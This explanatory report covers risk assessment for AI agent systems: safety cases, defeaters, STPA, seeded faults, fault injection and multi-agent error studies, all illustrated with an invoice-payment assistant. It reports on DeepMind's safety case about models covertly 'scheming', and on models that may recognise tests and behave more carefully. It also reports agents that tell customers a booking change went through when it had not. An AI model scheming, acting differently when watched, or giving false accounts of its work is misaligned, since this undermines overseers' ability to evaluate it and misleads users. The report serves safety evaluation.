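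The invoice company's proof would have the same limit, because it covers only the pathway in which a misread account number reaches the bank. The assistant could still choose the wrong supplier from the records. A fraudster's email could convince a clerk to change a supplier's account number, and the lookup program would then send the money to the new account. For a general-purpose agent, nobody can be sure that they have listed every remaining pathway. This is one reason Jackson and colleagues consider classical risk assessment a poor fit for such systems unless analysts adapt it considerably.

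Even for the pathway it does cover, the proof holds only if its assumptions are true. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for this, which is to estimate the chance that an assumption is false and treat every such case as a failure. Suppose the company thinks there is a 1 in 50 chance that, at some point in the year, a forgotten password or a careless settings change will let the assistant edit the supplier records. "Impossible" then means "no more than a 1 in 50 chance this year by this route". The company can reduce that figure by having a script try to edit a dummy supplier record every morning with the assistant's login. If the edit ever succeeds, the company should stop payments until it finds out why.

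## How safety cases and audits treat hypothetical pathways

The invoice company can claim that its assistant can't misdirect a payment by misreading a number, as long as the assistant can't edit the supplier records. To check this, a customer would need a single document that sets out the claim, the assumption and the results of the morning test. Engineers call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

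A certificate gives a result, while a safety case also gives the reasons, which lets a reader look for the weak one.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false. Evidence is something like a test result or a maintenance record. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. A simple case for the invoice assistant might look like this:

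- The top claim is that the assistant misdirects no more than ten payments a year.
- Three smaller claims state that the reading model, the checking model and the approver each err on no more than 1 invoice in 100.
- The evidence for each smaller claim is a separate test.
- The argument multiplies the three rates, which gives one misdirected payment a year.
- A side claim states that the three errors are unrelated, because otherwise nobody could multiply the rates.

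Even if all three tests are sound, the top claim could still be wrong by a factor of 1,000, because none of the evidence is about the side claim.

An unprecedented pathway can enter a safety case in three ways. If its writers think of the pathway, they can list it as a hazard and argue that the company has controlled it. If they don't, a reviewer can record it as a doubt. If nobody can resolve the doubt, the company can accept the pathway as a residual risk.

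### Recording doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), records doubts in the safety case itself. A "defeater" is a recorded reason why a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence may be wrong. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that a defeater can begin as vaguely as "I think there's something missing here". Somebody then has to investigate and either refute or sustain it. If they sustain it, the authors must change the case and perhaps the system. Until the doubt is resolved, the case is "open", and any claim that depends on the doubtful part counts as unsupported.

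One example is a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that the light is fine because the bulb, the switch and the wiring all work. A reviewer objects that a part could work today and fail next week. The electrician shows that the bulb is a long-life LED but has no similar evidence for the switch or the wiring, so the claim that the light is fine remains unsupported.

At the invoice company, a reviewer might attach a defeater to the side claim, saying that both models come from the same family and may misread the same digits. An evaluator could test the checking model on the reading model's own mistakes. If it misses about 1 in 100 of them, as it does with other wrong numbers, that is good evidence against the defeater. If it misses 40 in 100, the company loses about 40 payments a year even if the approver is as careful as usual. That makes the top claim of ten a year false,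 so the company has to fix the system or make a weaker claim.

This changes who has to produce evidence. A vendor can't answer the defeater by pointing out that nobody has recorded the failure, unless the record is long enough to support the claim. But an open defeater only shows where evidence is missing, so the critic hasn't shown that the claim is false.

A critic could abuse the method by attaching a thousand doubts to every case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, offer a partial answer. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including a reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and the conditions in which it applies. A vague doubt is acceptable as a start, but someone should sharpen it before the company pays for a test. (They tried the cards on only two case studies, so it isn't clear how much work they save.)

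Vendors can abuse the option of accepting a doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues allow this only if the risk is insignificant in both likelihood and impact taken together. Their software then treats the accepted doubt as false, so the case can close. A closed case may therefore contain pathways that nobody has ruled out, so a customer should read the list of accepted risks first. Small risks also add up, so a company that could safely accept ten might not be able to safely accept a hundred.

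British regulators' rule for such decisions is that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible for the risk may stop adding protection when more would cost grossly more than it is worth. The rule would clearly not require a €3 million safeguard against one €10,000 loss a year. The €30,000 phone calls are harder to judge because nobody has tested how often the errors coincide.

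Even a short argument needs very reliable parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a seven-part fragment of an argument about AI and cyberattacks. Being 95 per cent confident in the conclusion required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. Dividing the 5 per cent of permitted doubt equally among the seven parts leaves about 0.7 per cent for each. Adding the doubts does not understate their combined effect, even if they are related, but the sum leaves out any doubts that nobody wrote down.

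### Finding pathways without past failures

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding doubts of this kind before anything has gone wrong. It looks for unsafe interactions as well as failed components. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps. For the invoice assistant they might go as follows:

1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss is the company's money. The hazard is a payment instruction with an account number that doesn't belong to the supplier.
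2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to what, and what feedback they get. The approver commands the payment program, and sees the amount and a green tick from the checking model.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. The table does this for "approve payment".
4. For each unsafe command, ask why somebody would give it.

| Type of unsafe command | "Approve payment" at the invoice company |
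|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The approver leaves a correct invoice waiting, and the supplier charges a late fee |
| Given when it causes a hazard | The approver approves an invoice with the wrong account number |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The approver clicks before the checking model has finished |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A standing approval for one supplier stays in force after the supplier changes banks |

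The second row is the familiar failure, and carelessness is the obvious explanation. In Step 4, the analyst also examines the feedback. The approver takes the green tick to mean that the account number matches the supplier records, but it means only that the checking model has finished, even if the model skipped the lookup because of a "confirmed" label. The fraudster's clean invoice could get through this way.

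The analyst has found the interaction failure without relying on a past incident or any error rates. In this respect, STPA suits the same kind of problem as ISO 21448, which covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) recommends STPA for AI partly for this reason.

The analysis also produces a requirement that the payment program refuse any payment unless a lookup of that account number has succeeded. Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose this approach for AI agents in general. They would use STPA to find the hazards, then write rules that software can enforce, covering where data may go and the order in which an agent may use its tools.

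STPA produces descriptions, the lowest level of evidence, and doesn't estimate how often anything happens. It can also miss pathways that depend on connections left out of the drawing. If the analyst forgets that clerks can edit the supplier records, the analysis won't include the fraudster who emails a clerk. Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook* that the method can identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, which is fair for connections that the drawing includes but nobody had thought through.

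Language models can help with the repetitive part. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong. The invoice company should probably use a different family of models for this than for reading invoices, in case the analysis has the same blind spots as the system.

### What is "reasonably foreseeable"?

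STPA can produce more pathways than a company can investigate, so somebody has to choose which ones to pursue. The usual legal test is whether a risk is "reasonably foreseeable", the phrase that limits Article 9 of the AI Act. The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes misuse that may result from "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". This covers some combinations, but only where somebody uses a system in a way its provider did not intend.

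Neither phrase requires a past incident. But whether a danger was foreseeable can depend on how broadly a court describes it, as two British negligence cases show. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover slid into a vat of very hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later because of an unknown chemical reaction. The Court of Appeal ruled against the injured worker because the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, which was foreseeable.

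This is the same difficulty as deciding whether a failure "has happened before". If a court reasoned as in *Hughes*, an invoice vendor who could foresee misdirected payments would not escape liability just because nobody had foreseen that the typeface could contribute to them. However, these cases don't settle how a regulator will read Article 9.

The filter in aviation is stricter, since a pathway stays in the analysis as long as experts disagree about whether it could occur.

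In practice, the company's own analyst first decides whether to include a hypothetical pathway. An auditor or regulator may object later, and after an accident, when the pathway looks obvious, a court may decide whether it should have been included. Feakins and colleagues point out that anyone who wants a regulator to evaluate AI safety cases has to settle who chooses the hazards.

Lists of component risks are more useful for showing that a vendor had warning of a failure than for estimating its probability. OWASP published an entry on cascading failures in December 2025, so a vendor of AI agents would now struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

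### Safety cases for advanced AI

In 2024 AISI announced a programme of safety case "sketches", which set out the arguments and evidence that a full case might need. It judged that nobody could yet write a full case for models much more advanced than those available then.

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a more concrete case about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm this way only if it had both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It presented tests as evidence that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

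Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on this case for three months and reported their criticisms in Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind's safety framework sorts risks into misuse, AI research and misalignment but does not cover combinations of these, and the reviewers could not tell whether the case was meant to include a person misusing a model that was also scheming. DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters (reasons the case's argument might fail), but had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

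The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither case involved stealth. CrowdStrike is the stronger example because the reviewers had defined severe financial harm as more than $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than that. Both incidents show how reviewers can use past failures to refute a claim about an AI system that has never failed.

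DeepMind deserves some credit for publishing an explicit argument, because the reviewers could not have found these weaknesses without it. They were unable to establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide whether to release the model.

A customer who builds a product on such a model faces a harder task. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, attempted it for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They drafted a safety case and listed 18 defeaters. One of these concerned the claim that four protective properties were "jointly sufficient", which would hold only if no single failure could affect all four. They rated that defeater high in severity and left it open. They also changed the decision under consideration from deploying the agent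 to investing further in the controls and the safety case.

They found that AI developers do not give customers safety cases for a model as a component, as makers of car and railway parts do. They recommend that developers state the conditions under which their claims hold and describe how the model fails. If the suppliers of both invoice models did this, the company could compare the two descriptions and might find the typeface in both.

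Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, make the broader criticism that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on a few catastrophic hazards and on the moment of release, and do not try to cover every serious risk. In other industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. They also object to separate cases for separate stages of development, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

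A developer can fairly argue that no document covers everything and that a careful safety case about one hazard is better than none, as long as the case's top claim is limited to that hazard. The conclusion "This model can't cause severe harm by scheming" may be useful, but a customer can't infer from it that the model is safe in combination with a careless user.

The companies' wider safety frameworks have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The study measured what the companies had promised in writing, so some may do more in practice.

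### What an auditor attests

An auditor can report on whether a company has a process and follows it, or on how a system behaved. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 covers the company's process. Auditors normally read the documents first, then check a sample of records and interview staff. They return at least once a year, and the company needs a new certification audit every three years. At the invoice company, an auditor might open the three rows on component risks and ask who reviewed them and when. The procedure doesn't require anyone to plant a wrong account number and see whether the company sends money to it.

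ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates, including what their auditors must know about AI. A better-informed auditor is more likely to notice that the row for all three errors is missing. But since ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require that row, the auditor can do little more than mention it.

The company can change this itself. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to define its own process for assessing risk and then to apply it. If the company's procedure requires staff to look for combinations of errors behind each serious harm, the missing row becomes a failure to follow the procedure, which the auditor can report. A customer who wants more assurance from a supplier's certificate could ask the supplier to add that requirement to its procedure.

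Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large developers of advanced AI, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much these audits reveal will depend on the standard auditors use. If they compare a developer's conduct with its own published framework, vague promises will be easy to keep, and an auditor could truthfully report full compliance by a developer that never looks for combined failures. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development.

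Auditors of the EU's code of practice would have a related problem. The code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what that is.

The second kind of report might read, "In June, with version 4 of both models, the company paid none of 3,000 invoices with planted wrong numbers." This is much better evidence about the combined failure, but it may stop applying when version 5 is released. The reviewers of DeepMind's case argue that product tests alone are never enough for a system that could do severe harm, and that industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about the organisation. The invoice company needs both kinds of evidence, because only a working process ensures that somebody repeats the test after the update.

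### An entry in the risk register

A company keeps track of its risks between audits in a risk register, or hazard log. An entry for a hypothetical pathway should let a new employee see what people know, what they have assumed and what would change their minds. It also needs an owner with enough authority to act, such as the manager at the invoice company who can stop every payment. Finding such an owner can be difficult when several organisations are involved. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures between agents are beyond the reach of any one organisation's controls.

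| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Description | The reading model gives a wrong account number, the checking model passes it, the approver accepts it, and money goes to the wrong account. Suspected links: a typeface that confuses both models; a green tick that makes the approver less careful |
| Level of evidence | Level 2: separate tests of each step, no tests of the links, no known incident |
| Likelihood | Not measured. The separate error rates allow anything from 0 to 10,000 payments a year |
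| Assumptions | The measured error rates still apply to current invoices. Suppliers report missing payments within 60 days |
| Owner | Head of payments, who can stop payments and pay for safeguards |
| Status | Open. By 31 January, run the reading model's own errors through the checking model (€2,000), then decide whether to phone suppliers |
| Events that trigger a review | A change to either model, its instructions or its permissions; a wrong number that gets past both models; a supplier's report of a missing payment; otherwise every three months |

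If the test finds a strong link and the head of payments still decides against the phone calls, the status changes to "accepted". The entry should then include the reason, the name of the person who decided, and the date the acceptance expires.

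## Tests that can supply the missing evidence

The invoice company's risk register calls for one test, running the reading model's own errors through the checking model. If the company extends that test to the approver, it can replace "anything from 0 to 10,000 payments a year" with a fairly narrow range. Other pathways need different methods, and every method leaves something out.

### Planting known errors

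An evaluator starts with 100,000 old invoices whose correct account numbers the company knows because the suppliers got their money. The reading model reads them all again and gets about 1,000 wrong. The evaluator gives the misread invoices to the checking model, mixes the ones that model passes into the approver's ordinary work, and blocks any of these payments that the approver approves. Engineers call such planted errors seeded faults.

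Suppose the checking model passes 50 of the 1,000, and the approver accepts 20 of those 50. Multiplying the rates along the pathway gives:

0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002

That is 2 invoices in 10,000, or 200 misdirected payments a year, which is 200 times the estimate that assumes independence. A clean record of 10,000 invoices doesn't rule out this rate, because the company would still have about a 14 per cent chance of seeing no failures in that many invoices.

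The estimate rests on only 20 failures, so we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent of misread invoices get past both safeguards, or about 120 to 310 misdirected payments a year. The reading model's own error rate, measured on 100,000 invoices, adds very little uncertainty. Phoning suppliers pays for itself if it prevents three losses a year, so the company doesn't need a more precise figure to decide whether to do it.

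Seeding is efficient because only 1 in 100 ordinary invoices is misread, so testing 1,000 misread invoices provides about as much evidence about this failure as testing 100,000 ordinary ones. If none of the 1,000 had got through, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 in 1,000 misread invoices, or 30 payments a year. Testing 10,000 ordinary invoices without a failure gives an upper limit of 300 payments a year.

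The result depends heavily on which errors the evaluator plants. The checking model misses only 1 in 100 wrong numbers chosen at random. An evaluator who typed in random digits would therefore have seen it pass about 10 of the 1,000 instead of 50, and would have underestimated the link between the two models. The approver's figure is also rough because it comes from 50 invoices, and the true rate could be from about 26 to 55 per cent.

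The test also doesn't show why the approver accepted so many invoices. The green tick may have made the approver less careful, or the invoices that fool both models may be hard for anyone to read. The evaluator could separate these explanations by showing the same invoices to other approvers without the tick.

The test also covers only pathways that begin with a misread number, so the 1,000 would never include the fraudster's clean invoice, which the reading model reads correctly.

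### Choosing which combinations to test

A company that wants to test more than one pathway has too many to choose from. A framework that lists 40 risks has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering many combinations in each test.

Take three conditions that an evaluator can switch on or off. Testing every possible arrangement takes eight tests, but four are enough to try every pair:

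| Test | Confusing typeface | New supplier | Supplier lookup down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, which makes the table a covering array. No row has all three conditions switched on, so the tests could miss a failure that needs all three.

The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten on/off conditions have 1,024 possible arrangements, but 13 well-chosen tests cover every possible setting of any three conditions. There are 120 groups of three, each with eight possible settings, which makes 960 settings to cover, and each test covers 120 of them.

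Forty on/off conditions can be arranged in about a trillion ways, but they have only 79,040 three-way settings, where a setting is a choice of three conditions and whether each is on or off. A random test covers, on average, an eighth of the settings not yet covered, so some test always covers at least that many. An evaluator who picks such a test each time will cover every setting in at most 85 tests.

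This is useful only if most failures need few conditions. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo studied this for NIST in 2004, using reports of real software faults. In a web browser, a single condition triggered 29 per cent of the failures. Combinations of up to two conditions accounted for 76 per cent, and combinations of up to three for 95 per cent. No failure in the systems they studied needed more than six.

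Those systems were conventional software, which usually gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may give different outputs. If a mistake appears in only 1 run in 10, even under the conditions that trigger it, an evaluator needs to run each test 29 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, so 13 tests require 377 runs. The limit of six also may not apply to AI agents, which can respond to any detail of a long conversation.

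Testers usually can't switch on an entry from a risk list as it is written. They have to turn "language models fabricate answers" into a specific condition, such as "the reading model outputs a wrong number". A covering array also includes only the conditions that somebody thought of, so if nobody lists the typeface, the array won't deliberately test it.

A covering array is therefore useful for finding pathways but not for estimating how often they occur. If 3 of the 13 tests end in a wrong payment, it doesn't follow that 3 in 13 invoices will, because the evaluator chose the test conditions for variety rather than for how common they are.

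### Faults at handoffs, memory and tools

Some faults are hard to produce by changing the input. The supplier lookup might fail for two seconds during a busy afternoon, and an evaluator could wait months for that to happen. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of communication faults between AI agents, explains that many such faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Engineers instead cause them deliberately, a practice called fault injection.

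Reid and colleagues recommend injecting faults wherever information crosses from one part of a system to another. At the invoice company, an evaluator could try one at each kind of crossing:

- **A handoff.** Attach the label "confirmed" to a wrong account number before it reaches the checking model.
- **Memory.** Store a supplier's old account number where the models keep notes from earlier invoices.
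- **A tool.** Make the supplier lookup report a match without looking anything up.

The evaluator then checks whether the rest of the system contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse. This check requires good records, and a fault-free run for comparison also helps. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults at model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and marks each one in the run's log. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) pairs each run that contains a plausible wrong value with a clean run of the same task, so that researchers don't blame the injected fault for a failure that would have happened anyway.

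*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations with 12 types of injected tool fault, and the fault spread into the agent's later work in 52 per cent of runs. That figure is an upper bound, because the language model that judged the runs may have counted too many. The rate was only 4 per cent for the security faults among the 12 types.

Such a percentage is easy to overinterpret. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,191 tests with injected faults in simulated shop and airline customer service. In one type of fault, a tool reported that it had changed a flight booking when the booking had stayed the same. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs.

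In only 17 of the 101 runs, the agent relied on the report after seeing evidence against it. In 57, it never saw the unchanged booking. In the other 27, it saw the booking only after telling the customer that the change had gone through, or otherwise acting as if it had. The remedy for these 84 runs is to make the agent check the booking before it acts.

When the researchers made a small change to the interface, removing a cue that encouraged agents to re-read the booking, the number that re-read it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. This is one more reason for the invoice company's payment program to look up each account number itself.

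### What happens in teams of AI agents

Several studies have examined how errors spread among language-model agents that work together, using either naturally occurring failures or deliberately planted errors.

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts closely read about 150 of them and identified 14 types of failure. Three of the experts then labelled samples independently until they largely agreed. A language model, which matched the experts' labels 94 per cent of the time, labelled the full collection.

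The teams failed at 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks, depending on the system. About 44 per cent of the labelled failures came from the design of the system, such as agents repeating steps or not noticing that they had finished. Another 32 per cent were breakdowns between agents, and 24 per cent came from weak checking or stopping too early. In one case, the reviewing agents passed a team's chess program because the code compiled, although no agent had checked it against the rules of chess.

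Most of these teams ran on GPT-4o or models of similar age, so the failure rates are out of date. The weakness in checking may have persisted, since it came partly from how people set up the teams. When the researchers added a check of the final product against the original task, one team's success improved by 15.6 per cent with the same underlying model.

The study counts each kind of failure separately, so it doesn't show how often two of them had to occur together. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They traced 95 failed runs from two public collections, one of them Cemri and colleagues', from the first error to the end. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run.

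In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. In about 60 runs, then, an early error combined with a missed chance to catch it. At least one agent or tool detected something wrong in 31 per cent of runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

Combined failures among AI agents are therefore common enough to study, even if a particular one has never happened. The figures are tentative because an AI model, Claude, labelled each run from a single reading and rated its confidence as high for only 38 records. The sample also contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often teams catch their errors and succeed.

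Wang and colleagues found one of their results with a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on the labelling. In 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, a content filter at the model's provider shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. If the filter and the software both worked as their makers specified, this was an interaction failure, and testing either one alone would not have revealed it.

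Experiments with planted errors can show cause and effect. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) put one false statement into the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of six popular frameworks for building agent teams, every agent eventually relied on it, including in teams with a designated reviewer. Designating an approver or checking model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will catch errors.

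Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested how errors affect agents arranged in six workflows, such as a chain, a vote and a debate. The agents were given questions that required facts from several documents. When the error was in the input that the agents shared, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

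A common cause did much more damage than an error that had to spread by itself. This makes sense because agents that all receive the same false fact have nothing correct to compare it with. At the invoice company, a badly scanned invoice puts both models and the approver in that position, unless they can check it against a supplier record from another source.

A stronger model didn't solve the problem. The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy on clean questions in every arrangement, yet lost 21 to 33 points in the six workflows when the shared input was wrong. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. The wrong input cut one smaller model's accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent when all its agents could talk to one another, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a workflow with rounds of feedback.

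### Why tests of the parts miss failures of the whole

Reid and colleagues, of Australia's Gradient Institute, argue that agents that each pass their own safety tests may still be unsafe together. They give three main reasons. Some failures can occur only with at least two agents, as when the grid agents disagreed about what "stable" meant. Others can't be split into separate contributions from each agent, so there is no faulty part to find. And an error that would be harmless in one agent can grow as others build on it. These failures may also need many rounds of interaction to develop, whereas testers typically ask a model a question and mark its answer.

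The argument holds for most component tests, but not all. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined those measurements along the workflow to predict how strongly the whole system would react. Their predictions ranked the test conditions nearly correctly, with a correlation of about 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A simpler method, which predicted the final effect directly from the initial error, had a correlation of 0.47.

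An ordinary test measures how often the checking model makes a mistake, while Yu and colleagues' method comes closer to measuring what that model does when the reading model has already made one. The seeded invoices reveal this behavior, and a company that collects figures on it can learn a lot about the whole system from its parts.

The method was much better at ranking effects than at predicting their size, where its errors were only slightly smaller than those of the simpler methods. It could help the invoice company decide which link to fix first, but not predict how many payments the company will lose. It also requires the researchers to know what each agent passes to which others, so it would miss a connection that nobody had mapped.

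### From simulation to live use

The alternative is to run the whole system and see what happens, starting where mistakes are cheap. In their 2025 paper, Reid and colleagues describe four stages. For the invoice company they might look like this:

1. **Simulation.** Both models process invented invoices, and a simple program stands in for the approver. The evaluator can try hundreds of variations in a day.
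2. **Sandbox.** The exact models, instructions and permissions intended for live use process real old invoices, with no connection to the bank.
3. **Pilot.** The assistant handles real payments for a few suppliers, and a clerk phones each supplier before the money leaves.
4. **Full use with monitoring.** The assistant handles all payments, and somebody keeps planting wrong numbers and asking a sample of suppliers whether their money arrived.

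Each stage is a check on the one before. If the sandbox shows twice as many wrong payments as the simulation, the company should find out why before it starts the pilot. For instance, the invented invoices may have been too tidy.

Simulation can also measure the size of a harm, which a list of faults can't. In the example of the factory that orders materials for 105,000 units, Reid and colleagues suggest planting that one-digit misreading in a sandbox and adding up the cost of everything that follows from it, including the materials, the overtime and the trucks.

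Every simplification in a simulation can hide a failure. An agent that chooses well among three tools in a test may choose badly among 30. Short tests miss problems that take days to develop. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment, AI Village, in which agents from several companies shared a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, one agent mentioned a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. Another agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the agents then took the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. A one-hour test probably wouldn't have shown how persistent the mistake was.

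The pilot stage has a different weakness, because extra supervision can hide the failures the pilot is meant to reveal. If the clerk's phone calls catch every wrong number, the pilot will have a perfect record. The company should count the wrong numbers that reached the clerk, since each would have caused a lost payment without the calls.

Because a simulation is never quite like real use, Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. If the invoice company used a factor of 3, an estimate of 200 misdirected payments a year would become 600. The precaution is sensible, but nobody has a formula for choosing the factor, so the result is partly a judgement. Multiplying also can't account for a failure that never appeared in the simulation, because its simulated rate is zero and stays zero whatever the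 factor.

### Including the staff

A program can't stand in for the approver for long, because people get tired, trust a system that is usually right, and behave differently when they know someone is testing them. If the evaluator put all 50 planted invoices into one afternoon, the approver would soon notice and start reading every digit.

The approver handles about 4,000 invoices in a working day. If the checking model misses 5 per cent of the reading model's errors, around two wrong numbers already reach the approver each day. An evaluator can plant all 50 errors by adding two a day for 25 days, without changing the approver's job much.

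Reid and colleagues also suggest comparing what reviewers catch under normal pressure with what they catch when they have enough time. Suppose the approver catches 30 of the 50 at normal speed, and colleagues who get five minutes per invoice catch 45. Time pressure, or habits that come with it, would account for about 15 of the 20 misses. The other five would be hard even for a careful reader, and hiring more approvers wouldn't help much with those.

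Exercises can test more than a single click. In the factory example, Reid and colleagues would show a manager the inflated production plan and time how long it takes to trace the problem back to the misread chart. The invoice company could do the same with a misdirected test payment, and also time how long the head of payments takes to stop all other payments. If stopping them takes two days, the company could send another 8,000 payments through a faulty system in that time.

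Reid and colleagues recommend giving reviewers a sample of completed cases and asking them what happened, on what evidence, and where somebody could have stepped in. An approver who can't explain what the green tick means has probably been relying on it too much, regardless of the error rate.

These exercises are slow, and the results apply to particular people at a particular time. A new approver, or the same one in the week before a holiday, may do better or worse. Staff who learn about the planted invoices may become more careful for a while, which would make the process look safer than it is. Some companies might accept this distortion and plant errors permanently, since an approver who expects two a day has a reason to keep looking.

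### How far a test result carries over

Four problems limit what any test of a whole system can show about live use.

Test results can become outdated when the system changes. Reid and colleagues point out that a new tool or a reworded instruction in effect creates a different agent, and that agents can also adapt to one another while they work. The choice of model can decide the result. In SSCBench's airline test, GPT-5.6 Luna re-read the booking before acting in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never re-read the booking and relied on the report in all 30 of its runs. A company that swapped one of these models for the other would have to discard its test results.

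Outcomes are also partly random. For three of the models, He and colleagues repeated the same fault on the same task. In 11 of 89 cases, the repeats differed in whether the agent saw the contrary evidence in time. One run is therefore weak evidence that a system handles a fault well.

Repeating a test enough times to catch rare failures can be expensive. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to be fairly sure of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000. That is cheap for the invoice models, but if each run is a week of work by a team of agents and costs €20, the total is €60,000 for one version of one arrangement. Failures can also be hard to recognise. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing agent teams, failed runs often finish without any error message, and AI judges that see the same output can disagree about what went wrong.

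Finally, a model may recognise that it is in a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026 noted that this had become more common. If the model then behaves more carefully, the system will look safer than it is. Invented invoices from "Test Supplier Ltd" with the account number 12345678 could reveal the test. Using real old invoices largely avoids this problem, and the evaluator can check by asking another model to pick out the planted ones. If that model does no better than chance, the assistant probably can't tell them apart either.

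All four problems weaken a clean result more than a bad one. A test that produces a wrong payment shows that the failure is possible in that version of the system, regardless of randomness or cost. If no test produces one, the system may be safe, or the evaluator may have run too few tests or used unrealistic ones.

A bad result can mislead if the test made the failure too easy. An evaluator might have switched off a safeguard used in live operation, or planted a fault that never occurs there. Before treating a tested pathway as a real danger, the company should check that every safeguard was working and that the first fault happens in practice.

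The seeded invoices pass both checks. The reading model made those errors itself and makes about 27 more every day. Each invoice also had to get past the real checking model and the real approver. The estimate of 200 payments a year is therefore good evidence about live use until one of the models changes.

Suppose the evaluator makes the supplier lookup report a match without checking, and the money goes to the wrong account every time. This shows that nothing downstream catches such a fault, which may be reason enough to add a second check. But nobody knows whether the lookup ever fails that way, so the test supplies only one of the two numbers needed to calculate the risk. The company can start to estimate the other by sending the lookup a wrong account number every hour and counting how often it reports a match.

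## Near misses, incident records and the first real cases

If the rates from the planted invoices hold in live use, the approver stops about 300 of the 500 wrong account numbers that get past both of the invoice company's models each year. Each of those 300 is a near miss that the company gets without running any tests.

Near misses are most useful when the last safeguard works well. With an approver who caught 99 in 100, the company would lose about five payments a year and might wait ten weeks for the first loss, but it would see about two near misses on the first day.

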